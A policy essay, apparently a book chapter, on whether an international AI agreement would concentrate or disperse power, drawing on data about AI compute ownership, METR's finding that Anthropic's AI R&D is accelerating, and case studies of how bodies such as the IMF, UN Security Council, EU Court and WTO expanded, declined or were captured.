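Whether an AI agreement concentrates power depends first on what would happen without it. If many countries and companies would have comparable AI anyway, a body that could restrict them would probably take power from all of them. If one country or company would otherwise get far ahead of the rest, the same body might hold it back. There is some evidence for both outcomes, since a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but anyone can download a Chinese model that comes close to the best American ones.

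### Chips and data centres

The United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and its share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 10 per cent of the computing power but 18 per cent of the chips, many of which are weaker models.

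Ownership is also uneven across companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, though this figure uses a different count from the one above. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026.

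The companies with the best-known models often rent their computing power. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers, and that Anthropic's comes from Google and Amazon. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could badly hurt a rival by refusing to renew a contract. Universities can no longer do much to offset the power of these companies. Just Security noted that universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

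Chip production is even more concentrated, though different countries control different steps. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Two Korean companies and one American one make almost all the fast memory the chips need. Several governments could interrupt the supply, which gives them some leverage over the United States, but most of them depend on it for defence.

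### How export controls already distribute power

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so the US government can stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling them to a Chinese customer.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided countries into three groups for the sale of advanced chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, most other countries faced a cap, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy none. The Trump administration dropped the scheme in May, days before companies had to comply. The United States had imposed and then lifted a limit on the AI industries of more than a hundred countries, which had no vote on either decision. A treaty on chips should therefore be compared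 with present American policy rather than with an open market.

Some chips reach China despite the controls. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found in customs records that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap was all smuggled chips, it would represent about 80,000 of them, at an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. The large data centres in Liang's count have the equivalent of 12 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Smuggling on this scale could sustain a Chinese laboratory, but it would barely change the balance between the two countries.

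Some people think this concentration is good. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, which they expect to shape the global balance of power. In their view, the danger of a treaty is that it could close this window. Governments outside the coalition would have much less reason to want it open.

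### What METR found at Anthropic

A lead in chips matters far more if AI can use those chips to improve itself. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

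METR's central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

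Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers. That reason is slight evidence of concentration, since the company evidently believes it knows things about making AI that its rivals don't.

Anthropic also has models that nobody outside the company can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear once the internal models are included. Public rankings may therefore understate how far ahead the leading companies are.

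METR did not have the same access to OpenAI or Google as it had to Anthropic, so its finding does not show that Anthropic is getting further ahead of them. When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimated speed-up was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If all the leading American companies are speeding up together, developers with too few chips to do the same lose the most.

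### Why a doubling could lead to much more

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better methods as well as larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

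Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner. Cotra therefore estimates the current boost to Anthropic's researchers at around tenfold, though she is very uncertain about this. Better AI speeds up the researchers further, so the gains could compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

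Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers have more ideas will also want more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

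If AI doubled the labour and the company doubled its research compute, progress would also double. But the extra labour alone would raise progress by only 46 per cent, since 2<sup>0.55</sup> is about 1.46. With this correction, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

His correction makes it less likely that a small, clever company will pull far ahead. It makes it somewhat more likely that whoever owns the most chips will dominate, because good ideas are less useful to a developer that can't test them. Tadepalli also thinks it strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

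### Close rivals and downloadable models

Most of the evidence that power over AI would spread without an agreement concerns how quickly others catch up with the leading developer. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published the model and an account of how it was trained. OpenAI's lead did not give it a lasting monopoly on the method.

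Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The following month, it ranked third on one index, behind two of Anthropic's models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models, which are also Chinese, nearly a billion times. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

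Reaching a given level of AI performance also takes less compute over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind the leader needs about an eighth of the compute the leader used. This helps followers only if they learn the better methods, however, and the leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models than they once did.

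Downloadable models spread the use of AI much more than the ability to build it. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines doesn't need permission from the developer, Moonshot, but it can't train the next version. It depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models. Chatham House reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download them. If foreign downloads ended, nobody could recall the copies already in use, but those copies would gradually fall behind newer models.

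### Steep acceleration or slow institutions

These facts support very different forecasts. People who expect AI progress to accelerate sharply over a short period think being a few months behind could be disastrous. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level six months later. At today's pace, it is behind by six months of progress. If both advance ten times as fast and the delay stays at six months, it is behind by what would take five years at today's pace. The leader may then have weapons or cyberattacks that the follower can't defend against.

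If this forecast is right, one company or government would probably dominate without an agreement, and it might become the accidental world government that MacAskill and Hadshar fear. Even an agreement that gave the United States and China most of the power might then spread power more widely than having no agreement. But states might have only months to agree on it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of that change. An AI system may find a promising drug in an afternoon, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform the institutions that set this pace, but value them as a source of stability.

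They doubt that benchmark scores are a good measure of how close AI is to automating research, because most of the tests have answers that a computer can check. They see a growing gap on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's finding is compatible with this because it is also about well-specified tasks.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a laboratory's lead gives it much less power than the acceleration forecast suggests. Hospitals, courts, armies and regulators would still decide how to use its products, and rivals would have years to catch up. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. In that case, a treaty that limited who could build such models would mostly concentrate power, which is one reason they put more weight on making society resilient.

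Much of the disagreement is about whether a leading developer needs the slow institutions. It needs them to sell medicines or run schools, but may not if it mainly uses AI to build better AI, because that happens in its own data centres with no patients to recruit and few officials to persuade. A government could also put AI to military use without waiting for the rest of society. Even if the slow-institutions forecast is right, power could still concentrate, since a company can become dominant over 20 years as well as in one.

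### Spreading ownership through shares

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a way to spread the gains from AGI without a joint international project. Private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The country that hosts a company would regulate and tax it, probably more strictly than an ordinary business.

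The model's main attraction is that it mostly uses existing institutions, such as company law and stock markets. These are familiar, and founders are more likely to accept new shareholders than nationalisation, so the model could start quickly if AGI is close. Foreigners who own part of a company also have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom sees a kind of double veto, because a project would need support from both the company and its host government, while a state-run project would need only the government's.

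The most serious objection is that shares go to people with money. The poorest half of the world's adults, more than 2.5 billion people, own about 2 per cent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. If shareholdings followed wealth, they would hold about 2 per cent of the shares. Some critics also dislike rewarding the founders and early investors, who they think made a catastrophe more likely.

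Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily or buy shares on their citizens' behalf. Both remedies work best in rich countries. An American tax on an American company pays for American public services. Norway can buy shares through its sovereign wealth fund, but Malawi has no comparable savings. If investors came to expect AGI soon, share prices would also rise before poorer countries could raise the money.

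Owning shares gives people a claim on profits but often little control. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta but has a majority of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country's courts to protect them from its government. Open Global Investment could therefore make many people richer while leaving decisions about AI with a few founders and one government.

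### Measurements that would settle the question

A lead in AI is most dangerous when it lasts longer than the leader needs to turn it into irreversible control. If rivals are six months from catching up, power stays dispersed when winning control would take five years, but not when it would take three months. Better measurements of how long leads last and how long winning control would take would narrow the dispute more than further chatbot rankings.

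| What to measure | Result that suggests one dominant actor | Result that suggests dispersed power |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage, including unreleased models | It grows from year to year | Rivals keep closing the gap |
| The effect of AI on AI research | Progress keeps accelerating even when research compute grows no faster | The speed-up fades as experiments become the bottleneck |
| The cost of matching last year's best model | Only the largest owners of chips can afford it | Many companies and countries can |
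| The time from a new ability to economic or military power | Months | Years, during which others adapt |

Tracking the leader's advantage over several years matters most, because a single measurement cannot show whether a lead is lasting or temporary. It also requires collecting data inside several companies at the same time and in the same way. So far, outsiders have learned such things late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only in November 2026 that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, a four-month delay could use up much of the time left for negotiating an agreement.

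## Whether international bodies expand their mandates or lose their force

Governments that negotiate an AI agreement in a hurry will know far more about the body they are founding than about what it will become in 20 years. Critics of a global authority expect it to acquire powers its members never granted. Others expect the members to ignore it, stop funding it or let it fade away. Some international organisations have expanded their powers, others have declined, and a few have done both at different times.

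### Why mandates grow

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore traced the power of international bodies to the qualities that make any bureaucracy useful. Officials apply impersonal rules, so people tend to accept their decisions as neutral, and officials also have expertise and information that politicians lack. Barnett and Finnemore thought a common explanation for mandate expansion, that officials want bigger budgets and more staff, was too simple, since many NATO officials had opposed NATO's own expansion.

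Officials at international bodies can use their authority to help define the issues they work on. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee strongly influences who gets protection. After the Cold War, UN officials argued that security also depended on human rights and the environment, which gave international bodies a reason to intervene in matters that governments had considered domestic.

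One task can also lead to the next. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN and the European Union began training police in non-Western countries. Professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the training grew into a package of reforms. A mandate can expand this way without anyone seeking power, because each step makes sense to someone who wants the previous one to work.

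An international body's charter affects how far its mandate can expand. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *The Basic Set-Up*, contrast organisations founded as open-ended ventures with those that have one clear-cut task. An open-ended charter leaves more for staff and judges to fill in. Crises speed up expansion because a government that objects during one can look irresponsible. Courts have a further advantage in expanding their mandates because their judges, when interpreting a treaty, also decide how far their own powers extend.

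### Conditions on IMF loans

In 1944, the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave it two main jobs, overseeing a system of fixed exchange rates and lending to members that temporarily ran short of foreign currency. The founding agreement did not explicitly allow it to set conditions on a borrower's domestic policies. Britain's negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, wanted members to be able to borrow almost automatically, but the United States, which would supply much of the money, wanted the Fund to have discretion over loans.

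The American view prevailed. From 1952 the Fund's Executive Board, where member states have weighted votes, developed loans whose instalments depended on the borrower's policies. Members added this principle to the Fund's founding agreement in 1969. Early conditions were mostly about budgets and credit. The Fund lost one of its two main jobs when fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but its lending to developing countries grew, and its conditions spread to trade, privatisation and the structure of whole industries. In 1998, for example, Indonesia had to promise to end a clove monopoly run by a son of President Suharto.

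The IMF's Board approved each of these programmes, and a country could refuse one by not borrowing. Malaysia went through the same Asian crisis without an IMF loan. But refusing could mean economic collapse for a government about to run out of foreign currency. The Board later reversed part of the expansion. In 2002 it told staff to ask only for what a programme's goals required, and in 2009 it stopped treating missed structural reforms as a formal bar to the next loan instalment.

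### Two laws from the Security Council

Under the UN Charter of 1945, the Security Council can order states to act against a threat to peace. For decades it used this power mainly for particular countries and conflicts, as when it banned arms sales to South Africa in 1977. But on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and deny them refuge. The resolution had no end date. Much of its text came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so it bound every state to rules that governments could have declined by not ratifying the treaty.

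In April 2004, resolution 1540 did much the same to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This time the Council consulted for months and held an open debate, in which India and others objected to its acting as a world legislature.

All 15 Council members voted for both resolutions. The other 175 or so UN members had no vote but were legally bound to comply, because they had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Many were slow to do so, and the Council's committees relied heavily on governments' own reports. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so a government could pass a harsh law against its opponents and present it as an international duty. This is the advantage for national executives that Moravcsik described.

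### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited.

The agency's staff responded by making fuller use of the legal authority they believed they already had, for instance by taking environmental samples at declared sites. For anything beyond that, they drafted a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, and the agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines and any manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites, often with only 24 hours' notice.

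Each state had to agree to the protocol separately. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, applied it voluntarily for some years and stopped in 2021. Requiring consent therefore left gaps, including in the country that many governments most wanted to inspect. Refusing also became a disadvantage for some states in 2011, when the main nuclear exporters made the protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition for buying enrichment technology.

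### How European judges made treaty law supreme

Six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957 and gave its Court of Justice the job of interpreting their treaty. In a 1963 case, a Dutch company, Van Gend en Loos, complained that the Netherlands had raised a tariff on a chemical from West Germany. The Dutch and Belgian governments argued that a private company could not rely on the treaty to challenge the tariff, but the judges ruled that the relevant article gave individuals rights that national courts must protect, a doctrine known as direct effect.

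A year later, the Court established a second doctrine, supremacy, in the case of an Italian who had refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at nationalisation. Under supremacy, Community law overrides any conflicting national law. The treaty mentioned neither doctrine, and no government voted on them. Overruling the judges would have required every member state to ratify a treaty amendment, so a single government that favoured the rulings could protect them.

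National courts could still resist. Germany's constitutional court declared in 2020 that a European Court of Justice judgment about bond purchases had no force in Germany. But most national judges applied the doctrines most of the time, and governments eventually endorsed the supremacy of EU law in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, more than 40 years after the European court established it.

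The same design failed in southern Africa. *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (Lenz, 2017) describes a tribunal there that governments modelled largely on the European Court. When it ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, Robert Mugabe's government assembled a coalition of states that first sidelined the tribunal and then abolished it. The southern African judges had ruled against a president's government within a few years, whereas the European judges began with disputes over a chemical tariff and an electricity bill and had decades to win over national courts.

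### The WTO's missing appeal judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with an Appellate Body of seven judges, who heard appeals on points of law in trade disputes. A losing country could block a ruling under the earlier system, but under the WTO a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. In return, the founding rules barred the judges from adding to members' obligations or reducing their rights.

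American governments of both parties accused them of doing that. One quarrel was over "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping goods, meaning selling them abroad below its home price. Suppose the company sells one shipment at $10 below that price and another at $10 above it. The average gap is zero, but an official who uses zeroing counts the second gap as zero and finds average dumping of $5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice, while the United States insisted it had never agreed to give up zeroing.

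The United States could not overturn the rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, but it could block new judges, because each appointment needed every member's consent. It blocked all appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a court with no judges. More than 50 members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead.

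### How often international bodies die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had died by 2015. The count included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and it excluded bodies created by other international organisations. An organisation was considered dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had shown no activity for more than ten years.

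Successors replaced 61 of these organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other bodies, so almost half of the terminations were partial. Members dissolved 58, let 48 lapse through inactivity and allowed four to expire, so about 20 per cent of the original 561 ended without a formal successor. Across all the terminated organisations, the average lifespan was 23 years, and about a fifth lasted less than ten.

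Large international organisations are more likely to survive than small ones. Dijkstra and Debre's *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. Global bodies also outlive regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies die less often than economic ones. Security bodies are more likely to end without a successor. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, names outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

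An AI agency would be both a technical and a security body, and an older case suggests that security might matter more in a crisis. European states founded a conference in 1882 to make their railway equipment compatible. But armies also moved by rail, and after 1914 the rivalry between France and Germany deadlocked the conference, which dissolved in 1938. Governments that regard AI chips as military assets could similarly paralyse an agency that works on AI testing standards.

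### Bodies that survive without working

An organisation can also keep operating without achieving much. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) covers 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted from their size, distance and other ties. A "zombie" kept operating while its members traded less than predicted, and a dead organisation showed no activity. Across all the years, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

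Trade is a rough measure of an international body's success. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but became one of Africa's most active peacekeepers, so a body that does little for trade may still be useful in other ways. Dormant bodies can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, after Libya refused to take its turn in the chair, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

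Some organisations escape this condition by finding new work. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, gives the example of the World Bank, which was founded to finance reconstruction after the Second World War. The American Marshall Plan soon overtook that mission, and in the 1950s the Bank lent for a narrow range of projects, mainly in infrastructure and energy. In the 1960s its president, George Woods, turned it into a development institution with a large research operation. The European body that had coordinated Marshall aid also lost its purpose, and its members refounded it in 1961 as the OECD. Mandate expansion can therefore be a response to weakness, because an organisation that has lost its purpose has more reason to seek new work than a busy one.

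### Whether formal authority has grown

The written rules of international organisations have come to give them more authority. In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) compared 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010. On a scale from zero to one, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, with most of the growth after 1992. The rise in delegation is about as large as the difference between occasional arbitration between states and a permanent court that private parties can use and that can authorise retaliation.

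International organisations have rarely lost formal authority. Among 76 organisations followed over various periods since 1950, delegation rose in 44 and fell in five, while pooling rose in 37 and fell in 12. Lenz, who worked on the same data, found that general-purpose organisations increasingly empowered secretariats, courts and parliaments but seldom gave up national vetoes, while task-specific ones still relied more on majority votes. Organisations with high pooling have usually had it since their founding, so a new AI body may well keep its original voting rule.

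These averages leave out every organisation that ceased to exist before 2010, which probably makes the trend look stronger than it is. They also miss changes in practice that leave the written rules the same. The WTO's rules on appeals did not change when its appeals body ran out of judges, and the Security Council began to legislate without an amendment to the UN Charter.

An international body's formal authority can also grow while governments lose interest in it. Debre and Dijkstra (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, found little absolute decline in the number, powers, membership or output of international organisations. But they also found that mentions of these organisations in leaders' annual speeches to the UN General Assembly had peaked in 1996.

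### Do regimes only mirror power?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the interests and strength of states, argue that powerful states create international regimes to serve themselves and change or abandon them when their interests or relative strength change. They accept that regimes may last a while after such a shift, because renegotiating them is difficult, but think regimes have no real power of their own.

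The United States, the world's largest economy, disabled the Appellate Body after the court displeased it, which is good evidence for this view. Resolution 1373 began as an American draft. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes another good example, the commission that governed navigation on the lower Danube. The commission had its own ships, police and courts, which is more than most proposals would give an AI agency. Yet after the First World War the winners removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it, and it ended in 1939 when the balance of power on the river shifted again.

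The European Court is harder for realists to explain, because its judges ruled against the stated position of several governments and those governments complied. Realists can answer that the large members must have gained from the rulings overall. They may have, but if realists attribute every outcome to powerful states, no evidence could prove them wrong. Barnett and Finnemore similarly complained that scholars have no reason to look for independent power in organisations if their theories assume it does not exist.

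A leading state's departure is a better test of whether an organisation is only a tool of its strongest member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die as a larger share of its members leave. But the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival, and many such states later return, often after reforms. This may partly reflect which organisations dominant states choose to leave. Still, it suggests that organisations are not only tools of their strongest members.

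Even the WTO case is mixed, because the Appellate Body ruled against the United States for more than 20 years before Washington stopped it. If realists are right that rules restrain powerful states only for a time, a temporary limit on AI could still be valuable, since ten years might cover the most dangerous part of an AI race.

### Consent at the start and reversal later

In all five cases, states had consented to a founding treaty. The cases differ in whether each state also agreed to the new power and in how a state that objected could get rid of it.

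| New power | Did each affected state agree to it? | What an objector needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| IMF loan conditions | Yes, but often in desperation | A majority on the Executive Board, or another lender |
| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | No | A new resolution, which any permanent member can veto |
| Additional Protocol | Yes | To leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on three months' notice |
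| Direct effect and supremacy | No, though governments later endorsed supremacy | An amendment that every member ratifies |
| Appellate Body rulings | No | Three quarters of members to adopt another interpretation, or one member to block appointments |

International bodies that expanded their powers without states' consent did so faster and bound every member, while the Additional Protocol, which depends on consent, still does not cover every state after almost 30 years. But consent does not reliably predict which powers last. States consented to neither the European Court's doctrines nor the WTO Appellate Body's rulings, and only the doctrines survived. A single government could stop the Appellate Body by refusing to let its judges be replaced, but no government acting alone could do the same to the European Court.

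Consent matters more for who gains power, because a new power that binds those who approve it concentrates authority much less than one that binds only others. The Security Council's five permanent members helped write laws for everyone, and each could have vetoed any law it disliked. The IMF's large creditors vote on conditions they seldom expect to face. By contrast, the European doctrines applied to France and West Germany as fully as to Luxembourg.

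### How an AI body might change

An AI body would have trouble keeping its mandate fixed because the technology would keep changing. Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If training methods keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a developer could train an equally capable system two years later with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To keep controlling such systems, the body would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of the original and regulate many more developers. Critics would call this mandate expansion, but the rule would stop working without it.

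The International Maritime Organization deals with technical change through tacit consent. Since 1972 its members have been able to agree that a new rule will bind every state that does not object within a set time. Hooghe and colleagues note that the organisation adopted this method because growing membership had made ratification too slow. Tacit consent would suit testing standards for AI, but it would suit a ban on superintelligence much less well, because a state building superintelligence could exempt itself by objecting. For a ban, the treaty could instead set a range within which staff may move the ban's threshold, and require members to vote on any change outside that range.

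An AI agency's ability to hire technical experts would affect whether it loses force or gains power. Gray's 2018 study found that trade organisations were more likely to be functioning if their secretariats had real autonomy and were in cities where good staff would want to live. An AI agency would also have to compete for staff with companies that pay extremely well. Without enough experts, it could keep meeting and publishing reports but be unable to check what a developer says. If it does hire them, they will decide which models count as dangerous, and few governments will know enough to contradict them. Barnett and Finnemore saw such expertise as a source of independent power for international organisations.

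International bodies are most likely to expand their mandates without their members' consent through emergency powers. A body that can order a halt within hours of an incident cannot ask every member first. But the halt can expire after, say, 90 days unless members vote to renew it. UN Security Council Resolution 1373, which imposed counterterrorism obligations on all member states in 2001, never required such a vote.

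States could face this problem without founding an AI body. The UN's scientific panel has already suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If the Security Council agreed, it could impose AI rules on every country, as it did with terrorist financing. The United States currently rejects global regulation and would presumably use its veto, but a disaster could change its position as quickly as the attacks of 2001 changed much else. Nearly 180 states would then have to obey rules they had no vote on. Rules written within weeks of a disaster would also be less likely than a treaty negotiated beforehand to include an expiry date or a right of appeal.

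## How states and companies capture international bodies

An international body can keep the tasks its members gave it and still come to serve the interests of a particular state or company. For example, a development bank might still lend to poor countries but favor those whose votes a large shareholder needs. Critics of AI agreements expect leading states or companies to capture any AI agency in a similar way, whatever its charter says.

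### Telling capture from influence

Capture means making a body serve certain states or companies instead of its stated purpose. Testing for it requires knowing what the body would have done otherwise. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that decisions repeatedly shifted away from it and towards a particular party's interests, and show that this party intended and caused the shift.

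Much influence falls short of capture. A shipping company that tells regulators a cleaner fuel is not yet available may be protecting its profits and still be right. A large state that wins an open debate has only used diplomacy. Attendance lists and donations show who had an opportunity to capture a body, but only the body's decisions can show whether anyone did. The best studies therefore look for favours that begin when a country becomes useful to a powerful state and end when it stops being useful.

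### What a Security Council seat is worth

Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses these terms to test whether the United States pays for votes. It compares the aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by an average of 59 per cent, or about $16 million a year for a typical member.

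Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to a seat, rose in the election year, and fell back to roughly its old level once the term ended. This timing counts against two innocent explanations, that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs and that a country becoming more prominent wins both a seat and more aid.

Kuziemko and Werker also ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third of years, members received almost no extra American aid, while in the busiest third they received nearly 170 per cent more. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could not have timed their terms to coincide with busy years. This result is stronger evidence that a seat brings aid than the average increase of 59 per cent, which is only marginally significant.

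Aid from UN agencies rose by about 53 per cent in the busiest years. Most of the increase seems to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose directors had all been American since 1947. But donors reserve some of their UNICEF contributions for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing only its own money.

The study could not establish whether the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) came closer by comparing rewards with members' votes from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, and less closely allied states that did so received loans from the IMF. Members that voted against the United States got neither. Scholars have looked for the same behaviour by China, but *Strategies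 of a Rising Power* (2025) describes their results as inconclusive.

### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

A large IMF shareholder has reasons to reward a UN Security Council member through the Fund rather than pay it directly. The IMF's other members bear most of the cost, voters at home are less likely to notice, and the Fund pays in instalments that its board can stop. In *Global Horse Trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) looked for such favours in data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary Council members were in IMF programmes 34 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other countries.

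The gap remained, at about four percentage points, when Dreher and colleagues compared each country's years on the Council with its other years and controlled for debt, income and earlier borrowing, so the greater need of Council members does not fully explain it. Participation was not unusually high before or after a country's term. During the Cold War the effect appeared only among countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whose votes neither side could take for granted.

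Council members also got easier terms. In 206 agreements between 1997 and 2003, they accepted an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other borrowers, though few countries in the sample were on the Council. Members' loans were no larger. In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where Council members got more projects but not bigger loans. The large shareholders could apparently influence who got a loan more easily than how large it was.

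The elected members of the UN Security Council have very little formal voting power, but their votes are still worth buying because a nearly unanimous Council makes a war look more legitimate, both abroad and to voters at home. When Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq in 1990, the American secretary of state, James Baker, told its ambassador that this was "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". The United States cut off $70 million in aid, and Yemen got no IMF programme for six years.

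Counting the conditions on World Bank loans may exaggerate how much control powerful states have, because a country given fewer conditions can still face the most painful reforms. In *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, Winter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge earlier findings that countries aligned with the Bank's leading members receive fewer conditions, but find that powerful members did not determine other important aspects of those conditions.

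### How the United States influences the IMF

Randall Stone (2008) argues in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* that international organisations have informal rules alongside the formal ones, and that the informal rules let the leading state take temporary control when it cares enough. The United States had only about 17 per cent of the votes at the IMF at the time of his study. However, the Fund's managing director negotiates each loan with the borrower before the board sees it, and the board cannot amend it, so the United States can shape the proposal beforehand. It also has more staff and information than other members, and the Fund's headquarters are in Washington.

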